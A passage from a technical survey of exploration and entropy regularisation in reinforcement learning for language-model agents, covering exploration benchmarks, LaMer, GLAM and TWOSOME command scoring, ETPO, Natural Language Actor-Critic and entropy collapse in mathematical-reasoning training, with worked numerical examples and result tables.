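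Park and colleagues' maps are small enough to search completely. Depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever it can and otherwise backtracks, visits all n squares of a connected map in at most 2(n − 1) moves. With 64 open squares, that is at most 126 of the 192 moves allowed. The maps never change, so one visit to a square is enough to learn what is there.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse in the larger world of Minecraft, a building game. In *MineExplorer* (2026), they solved many one-step tasks but failed most tasks with several hidden prerequisites.

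When measurements are noisy, an agent must also decide whether to repeat them. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements in a simulated search for good proteins. Three models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. In one set of simulated data, another model relied too heavily on single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a simple scripted strategy did. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, much as the list of frontier squares helped on the grid.

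Researchers have tested some models released since April 2026 in other hidden worlds. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) has agents uncover a hidden canvas bit by bit. Claude Fable 5 searched it thoroughly with few repeat visits, but GPT-5.6 Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% on the harder level, even with a map of what it had seen. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved about 30% of a set of difficult mazes and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%, both with twice the usual number of steps.

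The strongest models have improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to its *Results* page, by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. Many smaller models remained below 6%.

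Memory made a large difference here too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model kept its earlier reasoning and could condense long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reports that the same two features raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort.

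Success alone does not show that an agent explored deliberately. ARC Prize found in 2025 that random search could solve some games in an early version of the test. The number of actions an agent takes is better evidence. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, so it is unlikely to have relied heavily on blind trial and error. However, ARC Prize acknowledges that these games are deterministic and have fixed goals.

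### Free exploration before a task

On Park and colleagues' maps, the agent explores to reach a goal. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents explore without a task. Each agent had up to 100 steps in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld or TextCraft, a text game about gathering materials and combining them using hidden recipes. The prompt contained only an instruction to learn as much as possible about the environment.

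For each environment, a program used the simulator's internal records to list checkpoints. These were places to reach, objects to find and actions to discover, such as opening a particular drawer. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent reached. Trying varied commands does not increase coverage if they reveal nothing new.

After exploring, the agent wrote a summary of what it had learned. Ye and colleagues gave this summary to a second agent, always the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and compared its success rate on tasks with and without the summary. The table gives averages over the three environments.

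| Exploring model | Coverage | Change in second agent's success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Only summaries from the two models with the highest coverage helped the second agent. The other summaries slightly hurt its performance, which suggests that a poor summary can be worse than none.

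Training on tasks with GRPO reduced coverage for both Qwen models. In one bedroom, the task-trained model stopped after a single look around, even though it wrote in its summary that it needed to explore further. Stopping early doesn't fully explain the drop, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B covered slightly less than the untrained one despite taking more steps (35.5 versus 19.2).

To fix this, they mixed two kinds of attempt in GRPO training. In five out of six attempts, the model received a reward for completing a task. In the sixth, it had no task and its reward was its coverage. The training objective had a KL penalty but no entropy bonus.

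After the same number of training updates, Qwen3-4B's average success rate without prior exploration was 73.9% with training on tasks alone and 77.2% with mixed training. Exploring first raised the mixed model's rate to 79.5%, while the task-only model's rate fell slightly to 73.5%. Exploring first takes extra steps, so the rates with and without it are not compared on equal terms.

The failed attempts suggest why. The task-only model repeated an action in 63.4% of cases, compared with 24.9% for the mixed model. It never recovered from an error, while the mixed model recovered in 20.1% of cases. In one attempt, the task-only model ended by trying five times in a row to cool a mug with the fridge, although it was not at the fridge.

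In ALFWorld, the best results came from five task attempts for every exploration attempt. When the ratio was reversed, success was lower, and exploring before the task reduced it further, from 79.5% to 73.2%. The method needs a simulator that can supply a list of checkpoints. Most real websites have no such list, and Ye and colleagues note that many real environments are too large to explore fully in advance.

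### Learning to explore across attempts

Coverage rewards every discovery on the list, whether or not it helps with a later task. Meta-reinforcement learning instead rewards exploration for the success it leads to. It trains an agent on many related tasks so that the agent learns to adapt to a new one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model agents with a method called LaMer.

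In LaMer, the agent has up to three attempts at a task, each from the same starting state. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The next prompt includes the reflection and the earlier attempts. The model's weights stay fixed during these attempts, so the agent adapts only through its prompt.

LaMer gives an early attempt credit for later success. An action's return is the discounted reward from the rest of its own attempt, plus the returns of later attempts, discounted by a factor of 0.6 per attempt. Suppose the agent spends its first attempt at the egg task opening containers and runs out of time, then uses what it saw to succeed on the second attempt with a return of 0.7. Standard training would give the first attempt a return of zero, but LaMer gives its first action a return of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the algorithm can reinforce the search that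 found the eggs. It trains the written reflections in the same way, using the reward from the next attempt.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, MineSweeper and WebShop, and compared LaMer with the GRPO variant by Feng and colleagues, using the same number of attempts per update. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, is fully visible, while MineSweeper and WebShop hide information. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

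| Environment | Standard, 1 attempt | LaMer, 1 attempt | Standard, up to 3 | LaMer, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

In the two environments with hidden information, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some immediate success to gather information. The best weight for later attempts was 0.6 in Sokoban and WebShop and 0.9 in MineSweeper.

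Jiang and colleagues also measured the entropy of whole attempts by sampling several per task and counting how often the model repeated the same sequence of states and actions. The untrained model had the highest entropy but solved few tasks. Standard training produced the lowest entropy, and LaMer fell in between. LaMer's objective contains no entropy term, so it produced more variety than standard training did as a by-product of rewarding attempts that helped later ones.

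The agent's success rate also depended on what it kept in memory. It solved 80.5% of MineSweeper boards within three attempts when its prompt contained only reflections, 74.4% when the prompt contained both reflections and the earlier attempts, and 69.5% when it contained only the earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give more focused guidance.

LaMer also did better on new kinds of task. After training on four types of ALFWorld task, it solved 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, a type it had not trained on, compared with 58.1% for standard training. Training took about twice as long because the agent must finish each attempt before it can use what it learned in the next. The method also relies on restarting from the same state. An agent that buys the wrong shoes in the WebShop simulator can start again, but with a real purchase it would already have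 spent the customer's money.

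## ETPO: soft value learning with a language model as the policy

Soft actor-critic learns a value for each action and derives the action's probability from it. To do the same with a language model, a designer has to decide what counts as an action. Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization (ETPO, 2024) treats each token as an action with its own soft value, whereas two slightly earlier methods treated each whole command as an action.

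### Scoring commands

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to act in BabyAI-Text, a grid world described in words. The agent has to reach objects, move them and unlock doors, using six commands such as "turn left" and "pick up". The method, GLAM, calculates the probability that the model would write each command, then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. This gives an explicit policy over executed actions and ensures that the agent always chooses a valid command. PPO then adjusts the model's weights.

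With a 780-million-parameter Flan-T5, GLAM reached a success rate of 80% after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings and chose commands through a new output layer was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps.

A command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer commands tend to be less probable. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a three-token command has a probability of 0.125 and a seven-token command 0.008, so the model picks the short one 16 times as often. This matters little in BabyAI-Text, where all the commands are short, but more in a simulated kitchen, where the model chooses between commands like "pick up the tomato" and "serve the dish".

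Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrected for length in TWOSOME, a method from *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*. Their first correction divides a command's log-probability by its number of tokens, which would give both commands in the example a score of 0.5. They found that this overcorrects slightly. The word "chop" consists of the tokens "ch" and "op". "ch" usually has a probability of at most 20%, but once the model has written it, "op" has a probability of 90–99%. If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.95, the word has a probability of 0.095. Dividing its log-probability by two raises the score to 0.31, only because the word is split into two tokens. Dividing by the number of words instead leaves the score at 0.095.

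Tan and colleagues tested both corrections with LLaMA-7B on two cooking tasks and two household tasks, all partially observed. The version that divides by the number of words learned the best policy in all four. Without a correction, the model learned quickly at first in three of the tasks, then its performance dropped sharply. The bias towards short commands speeds up learning when the short commands are right, but it makes training unstable.

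Command scoring makes the entropy over executed actions easy to calculate, but it needs a complete list of valid commands, and the model must process each one before every move. Carta and colleagues divided this work among several copies of the model, and Tan and colleagues describe the extra computation as a major limitation. No such list exists when the action is a search query or a computer program. ETPO's test task allows outputs of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,016, or about 10¹¹⁵³ possible outputs.

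### A reference policy in place of uniform choice

An entropy bonus pulls a policy towards uniform choice. This is a poor baseline for language, because at most points in a sentence nearly every token in the vocabulary would be wrong. Wen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement*, instead penalise departures from a reference policy π₀, which is the language model before training:

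J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − α KL(π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ)))].

Here s is the text the model has received. The derivation of the soft policy works as before, except that each exponential now has the reference probability as a factor:

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)/Z

V(s) = α log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Z is again the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A uniform π₀ cancels out, leaving soft actor-critic's policy.

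Suppose that one token has a Q-value of 1, another 100,000 tokens have a Q-value of 0, and α is 0.2. Then exp(Q/α) is e⁵, or about 148, for the good token and 1 for each of the others. With a uniform baseline, the good token gets a probability of 148/100,148, or about 0.15%, because there are so many other tokens. This happens even though the agent's estimate of its value is exact. If the baseline is instead a reference policy that gives the good token 1% and the others 99% between them, the good token's probability becomes 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%.

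The new objective still contains an entropy bonus, because the penalty −α KL(π ‖ π₀) equals α H(π) plus α times the average log-probability that the reference policy assigns to the agent's choices. The agent can therefore vary its choices among plausible tokens with little penalty, but it is penalized heavily for varying them among implausible ones. With α = 0.2, always choosing a token with a reference probability of 0.5 carries a reward penalty of 0.14. If the reference probability is one in a million, the penalty is 2.8.

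A reference policy also removes one side effect of the original entropy bonus. Yu and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for entropy at every step can gain by prolonging an episode. The new objective instead subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative, so extra steps can add a penalty but not a bonus.

However, tokens that the reference policy makes almost impossible remain hard to discover. The 60% in the example assumes that the agent already knows the good token's value. Until an attempt reveals it, the Q-values are all alike and the policy equals the reference policy, which tries the token about once in 100 attempts, compared with about once in 100,000 for uniform choice. But if the reference probability were one in a million, uniform choice would find the token ten times as fast. Even after learning the token's value, the agent would choose it only 0.015% of the time. Lowering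 α to 0.05 would raise that to 99.8%, but it would not help an agent that had not yet tried the token. Foster and colleagues' coverage coefficient, described earlier, measures the same dependence on what the original model already considers likely.

The reference policy also brings back the preference for short commands. In the earlier example, the three-token command is 16 times as likely as the seven-token one. With α = 0.2, the longer command needs a Q-value 0.55 higher to become equally likely.

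The same kind of penalty was already common in preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In preference training, a second model learns from people's judgements to score responses, and the language model learns to increase its score minus a KL penalty for departing from its original behaviour. Wen and colleagues describe preference training as an approximation to their objective. Because the two penalties have the same form, adding a KL penalty to the reward is already a kind of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the original model as the baseline.

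### Values for single tokens

The formula for the soft policy needs a Q-value for every action, which is impossible with 10¹¹⁵³ of them. Wen and colleagues therefore give a value to each token, given the tokens before it. Let an action a consist of the tokens w₁ to wₙ. For every token except the last, the target for its Q-value is

Q(s, w₁…wⱼ) ← E[Q(s, w₁…wⱼ₊₁)] − α KL(s, w₁…wⱼ),

where the expectation is over the policy's choice of the next token, and the KL term compares the policy with the reference policy at that choice. For the last token, the target is

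Q(s, w₁…wₙ) ← r(s, a) + γ(E[Q(s′, w′₁)] − α KL(s′)),

where w′₁ is the first token of the next action. The reward enters only here, because the environment responds only to a complete action. Each token's value is thus the soft value of the position it leads to.

A two-token command shows how this divides credit. Suppose an agent can write "open" or "close" and then "fridge" or "drawer", and the reference policy assigns equal probability to both options each time. "Open fridge" has a value of 1, the other three commands have a value of 0, and α is 0.2. After "open", the soft value is 0.2 × log(½e⁵ + ½), or 0.86. After "close", it is 0. The token "open" therefore has a Q-value of 0.86, even when the agent then writes "drawer" and gets no reward. A method that gives every token in a command the same credit would also penalize "open" for that failure.

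The token-level policy also chooses whole commands with the right probabilities. It writes "open" with probability 0.987 and then "fridge" with probability 0.993, so it writes "open fridge" 98.0% of the time. Applying the soft policy directly to the four commands gives 148/(148 + 3), which is also 98.0%.

Wen and colleagues prove this consistency in general. The probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the KL divergence for the whole action is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Substituting each token's target into the previous token's target then gives the ordinary soft update for whole actions. The proof applies to exact values, not to a neural network's estimates.

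It also requires that γ apply only between actions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, only 8% of a reward given at the end of a 256-token program would reach the first token, so the agent would favour short programs. When Wen and colleagues tried discounting within actions, performance fell.

Between actions, the discounted value of the next state lets a later success count towards an earlier action. In ETPO's test task, a program that crashes earns −1, and the model may then correct it. If the correction earns 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the first program's return is −1 + 0.99 × 0.8, or about −0.21, leaving out the KL terms. If the first program and the next four all crash, its return is about −4.9. The critic can therefore learn to assign higher values to programs whose errors are easier to repair.

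Wen and colleagues say that the decomposition reduces the space to explore from the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output length to the vocabulary size times the length, or about 8.2 million values for 256 tokens. But this counts the token choices along a single output, and the number of different beginnings a program can have still grows exponentially with length. The decomposition reduces the computation for each update. To find good programs among the 10¹¹⁵³ possible outputs, the agent still depends on the reference policy and on the critic's ability to generalise.

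ETPO alternates critic and policy updates as soft actor-critic does. The policy, the critic, the critic's slowly changing copy and the fixed reference policy all start as copies of the original language model. For each token position, the algorithm calculates the soft policy exactly by adding up 32,016 terms, then moves the policy towards it by reducing the KL divergence between them. The equations in the main text include the reference policy in this last step, but an appendix leaves it out, which would make the baseline uniform again.

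The penalty measures variety in tokens, so two programs that differ only in variable names count as different even though they do the same thing. It also adds up over long outputs. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2.56 nats over 256 tokens, which reduces the reward by 0.51 at α = 0.2.

### The code-writing experiment

Wen and colleagues tested ETPO on writing machine-learning code. CodeLlama-7B, a 2023 language model, received a short description of a dataset and had to write a Python function that trains a classifier on it. If the code ran, the episode ended and the reward was the classifier's ROC AUC, a score between 0 and 1 that measures how well the classifier separates the classes. If the code crashed, the model received a reward of −1 and the error message, and could try again, with up to five attempts per episode. The experiment used 14 datasets, each randomly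 split into training and validation data in five different ways.

The main baseline, PPO-KL, used the same penalty for departing from the original model but gave all the tokens in a program equal credit. The other two baselines were CodeLlama-7B and GPT-4, which had no further training but got the same chance to correct errors. The table gives the best score each method found in 500 steps, averaged over the datasets.

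| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, untrained | 0.7965 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 0.7973 |
| PPO-KL | 0.8005 |
| ETPO, discounting within actions | 0.8015 |
| ETPO, no second attempt after a crash | 0.8037 |
| ETPO | 0.8090 |

ETPO's advantage over PPO-KL is 0.0085, and more than a third of it comes from one small dataset, Balance Scale. In one run on that dataset, the model's first program used a random forest and scored 0.75. By step 16 the model had switched to logistic regression with rescaled inputs, which scored 0.87, and by step 224 to a small neural network, which scored 0.90. At step 496 it found better settings for the network and reached 0.93. The best program from the untrained model scored 0.88.

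Picking the best of 500 results on the same validation data that supplies the score favors lucky results, so the best score is weak evidence of how reliable a typical program is. The average reward during training is more informative, and Wen and colleagues report it for four of the datasets. Untrained CodeLlama-7B did far worse than GPT-4 on this measure because much of its code crashed. PPO-KL improved faster at first, since equal credit reaches the early tokens of a program immediately, but its training later became unstable. ETPO, which passes value back one token at a time, improved more slowly and steadily and ended above both PPO-KL and GPT-4.

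Training barely changed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Its perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose from 5.985 to 5.987 on Wikipedia articles. A penalty for moving away from the original model should have this effect, but Wen and colleagues did not repeat the test without the penalty or with a uniform baseline. PPO-KL also had a KL penalty, so its comparison with ETPO mostly reflects how the two methods assign credit and does not show how much the entropy in the objective contributed.

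The task also requires little of the exploration that an agent needs in a hidden kitchen. An episode ended as soon as a program ran without error, so within an episode the agent could learn about a dataset only from error messages. CAAFE, which combines expert-designed classifiers with data features suggested by GPT-4, scored higher than ETPO on half of the datasets, including tic-tac-toe, where it scored 0.95 and ETPO scored 0.75.

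Later methods have kept the reference policy more than ETPO's way of assigning credit. The GRPO set-ups described earlier penalise departures from the original model but have no critic. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) extended GRPO to tasks with many steps by giving every token in an episode the same advantage, calculated from the episode's total reward. This is coarser than PPO-KL, which scored each program separately. They chose this approach over an actor-critic method because it needs less memory, which leaves room for larger models or longer prompts. Their trained three-billion-parameter model outperformed an untrained 72-billion-parameter one by 50% on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, although results varied widely between training runs.

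### A critic that writes text

A token's Q-value shows the agent that a choice was poor, but not what would have been better. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Q-value with a written critique. Its method, NLAC, uses one language model for every role, with a different prompt for each.

The critic reads the history and the agent's latest action, predicts in a few sentences what will happen next, and judges whether the action was the best one. If not, it explains how to improve the action. Its training resembles the critic update in soft actor-critic. The algorithm takes a recorded step and gives the environment's response to a slowly changing copy of the model. The copy predicts the rest of the episode and combines the response and its prediction into one description. The critic then learns to write such a description without seeing the response.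 As in soft actor-critic, each update needs only one recorded step, so the algorithm can reuse old data.

To improve the policy, the model reads its own action and the critique, then writes a revised action. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the revised action when it sees only the history. In one game of Twenty Questions, the hidden object was a raisin, and the agent had established that it was a fruit, not red and often found in salads. The agent next asked whether the object was green. The critique was that going through the colours one by one ignores taste and size, and the revised question was whether the object is common in fruit salad.

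Hong and colleagues compare this step to the policy update in soft actor-critic, since both move the policy towards a better target. But soft actor-critic's target is proportional to exp(Q/α), and a critique doesn't provide a value for Q. Hong and colleagues instead assume that critiques can be ranked from worse to better. A ranking is enough to identify the best action, but a soft policy also depends on how much better that action is than the others.

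NLAC's training objective no longer has an entropy bonus or α. The policy's loss is −log π(aʳ | s), where aʳ is the revised action. Averaged over many revisions, this equals the entropy of the revisions plus the KL divergence from their distribution to the policy. Each update treats the revisions as fixed examples, so only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when the policy matches the distribution of revisions. If the model revises the same action in two ways equally often, the policy learns to use both, but if it always makes the same revision, the policy's entropy falls towards zero.

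The critic's loss does encourage another kind of variety. Hong and colleagues chose its form so that the critic would learn the full range of possible futures. This range reflects uncertainty about what the environment will do, and learning it does not reward the agent for varying its actions. Their experiments also used only one predicted future per critique.

The NLAC experiments used Twenty Questions and τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. On τ-bench, the agent trained on retail requests and was tested on airline requests to see whether the skill transferred. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method solved. "Pick the best" is a variant of NLAC in which the model samples several actions and learns the one with the best critique, instead of revising an action.

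| Model and method | Twenty Questions | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 17.2 | 31 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 18.4 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pick the best | 24.2 | 29 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NLAC | 26.0 | 42 | 22 |
| QwQ-32B, PPO | 24.0 | 52 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B, GRPO | 25.6 | 49 | 39 |
| QwQ-32B, pick the best | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
| QwQ-32B, NLAC | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The comparison with "pick the best" is the most relevant to exploration, because that variant can learn only from actions the policy already samples, while a critique can lead to an action the policy would almost never have tried. Revision helped most in the retail task with the smaller model, where it raised success from 29% to 42%, and made little difference in Twenty Questions. On competition mathematics, where the agent takes only one action, NLAC had no consistent advantage over the other methods.

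In principle, a designer could turn the critiques back into numbers and restore α. Hong and colleagues did the conversion to check their critic, asking a separate language model to read each critique and estimate the probability of success. These estimates explained 33% of the variance in actual returns on retail tasks, compared with 18% before training. A critic trained to predict a number directly explained 41%. The written critique therefore predicts returns less accurately, but training with it produced a better policy than PPO did, which also trains a numerical critic.

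Hong and colleagues acknowledge that NLAC relies on the base model to predict plausible futures and make useful revisions. Their proof that it converges to the best policy assumes that revisions never make an action worse. ETPO depends similarly on the original model, but its objective at least penalizes abandoning options that the original model considered likely. In NLAC, training on a mistaken critique can make the policy less likely to choose a good action, and there is no entropy term to keep that action in use.

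## Entropy bonuses in training for mathematical reasoning

Researchers have tested entropy bonuses on language models most closely with mathematics problems that have a single answer, a simpler setting than an agent's. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with an answer. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

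The prompt for a mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to gather information within an attempt. It still has to vary its attempts for GRPO to learn from them, and the reward arrives only after hundreds or thousands of tokens. Agents are trained with the same methods and can lose entropy in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy over tokens fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

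### Entropy collapse and a fitted law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. In every run, the average entropy per token dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. In runs of 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted on average for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

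A simple formula fitted the relationship between the two:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.6. Accuracy is then 33% at an entropy of 1 nat, 44% at 0.5 nats and 49% at 0.1 nats. At zero entropy it reaches b − a, or 50%, and the formula allows nothing higher.

Cui and colleagues fitted the constants to the first 36 training steps of several Qwen2.5 models, then predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve for the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the constants depend on the model and the data. Cui and colleagues conclude that training increases reward by using up entropy, and that the gains stop when no entropy is left.

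The fit alone does not establish a causal link between entropy and accuracy. Within a run, entropy falls while accuracy rises, and both level off, so a smooth curve with two adjustable constants could relate them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers using other models, or training data from another policy, have seen different patterns.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over the tokens of a response. When entropy is close to zero, the gradient is therefore also close to zero, and training stops whether or not the model's answers are right.

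### Why entropy falls

A language model calculates each token's probability from a score called a logit. Cui and colleagues show that, for a small update, the change in entropy at one position is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π(a | s), A(s, a)),

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of token a, and the covariance is taken over the policy's own choices. This version applies to an idealised update called the natural policy gradient. The version for the ordinary policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the token's probability. Entropy falls when the likelier tokens have the higher advantages.

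Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one, the tokens' advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, respectively. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then 0.198, so an update with step size η = 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.02 nats from its initial value of 0.325. If the unlikely token is the right one, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises by the same amount.

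Pretrained models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so the first case is more common. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger for easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicted whether it was right.

A tiny share of tokens dominated the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but for the top 0.02% of tokens it was 5.65. Cui and colleagues therefore designed two methods that restrict only those tokens:

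- **Clip-Cov** randomly selects 0.02% of tokens from those with high covariance and leaves them out of the update.
- **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of the total for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one, and penalises the policy for moving away from the probabilities it had when it wrote them.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. "Clip-higher", a setting from the 2025 training recipe DAPO, raises the upper limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability.

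| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The gain for the larger model came mostly from the hardest tests. On AIME, a US mathematics competition, KL-Cov raised the model's score from 21.8 to 36.8 on the 2024 edition and from 16.2 to 30.8 on the 2025 edition. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, the score rose only from 84.2 to 84.6. Once GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. But when Cui and colleagues adjusted their methods to hold entropy at different levels, they found no relationship between entropy and accuracy.

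### A plain bonus and its bias

Both methods are substitutes for the entropy bonus, which Cui and colleagues had tried first. With α at 0.0001 or 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. At 0.005 entropy stayed stable, but the model was no more accurate than the alternatives. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also kept entropy stable, but accuracy fell.

Shen offers an explanation for the weak results. Training with a bonus stops when the gradient of the combined objective is small, say at most ε. Shen proves that the expected reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

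ε²/(2αC) + α(T log V − log N),

where T is the maximum response length, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, N is the number of correct responses, and C depends on how much probability the policy gives to the states and tokens it needs. The first term is the benefit of the bonus. Without one, the corresponding bound is proportional to ε instead of ε², so it shrinks more slowly as training converges. The second term is a bias, the price of rewarding something other than correct answers.

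If there is only one correct response, the bias term is αT log V. With α = 0.001, a response length T of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary size V of 150,000, it is about 11.9. For a game with 100 steps and ten actions per step, the same α gives 0.23. This difference would explain why a bonus that works in games might fail in language.

However, an upper bound of 11.9 does not prove harm. The reward for a correct answer is 1, so the shortfall can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound is so high because the last step of the proof assumes that the policy could be completely random. An earlier step uses the policy's actual entropy, which gives a bias of at most 0.3 for a model that averages 0.3 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

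In theory, the harm also depends on whether the bonus counts future entropy. With α = 0.001, the full maximum-entropy objective would give 1,000 random tokens a bonus of 11.9, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the best policy would write gibberish. The experiments use the simpler bonus, which leaves out future entropy. With that bonus and the same α, if one token keeps the chance of a correct answer at one half and another reduces it to zero, the second would be e⁻⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as the first in the final policy, so it would practically never appear. Neither calculation describes real training, which starts from a pretrained model and takes a few hundred small steps, so the harm has to be measured in experiments.

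Shen first tested the entropy bonus on an artificial task with a single step and 100,000 possible actions. A few optimal actions earned a reward of 1, another 500 earned 0.2, and the rest earned nothing. The bonus improved on ordinary training when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were. The total number of actions stayed the same, so this result supports the idea that the scarcity of correct answers is the problem.

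With real language models, the plain bonus helped slightly. Shen trained three models with GRPO alone, with a fixed bonus, and with AEnt, a modified bonus described below. The table gives the mean percentage score over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Plain bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
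| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |

For at least the two smaller models, Shen used the checkpoint with the highest test score for each method. This favours lucky results, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little. Training with the plain bonus also became unstable. The first model's entropy began to fluctuate widely after about 175 steps, around the time that its entropy under GRPO collapsed, and scores stopped improving with both methods.

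### Leakage over long outputs

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) blame output length. An entropy bonus moves a little probability from sensible tokens to each of the roughly 150,000 others, nearly all of which would be nonsense at that point. If nonsense tokens receive a total probability of ε at each step, a response of T tokens contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.1%, 97% of responses are free of nonsense after 32 tokens and 60% after 512. After 8,192 tokens, the limit Huang and colleagues use for mathematics, only about 0.03% would be.

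This argument assumes that one bad token ruins a response, but a model that checks its work can sometimes recover. The leak's persistence also needs explaining, since the final policy under the simple bonus would almost completely avoid ruinous tokens. The leak probably persists because the reward can discourage a token only after an attempt has included it, while the bonus acts on the whole vocabulary at every update.

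Huang and colleagues tested the effect of output length by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO under different output limits. They used the MATH dataset of competition problems and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With short limits of 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, an entropy bonus with α = 0.0001 or 0.001 improved accuracy. The benefit disappeared as the limit grew, and at 4,096 tokens or more on MATH, every α they tried made the model worse. With α = 0.01, Countdown accuracy was 30 points lower than with ordinary PPO at 32 tokens and 64.1 points lower at 512 tokens, where it was about zero.

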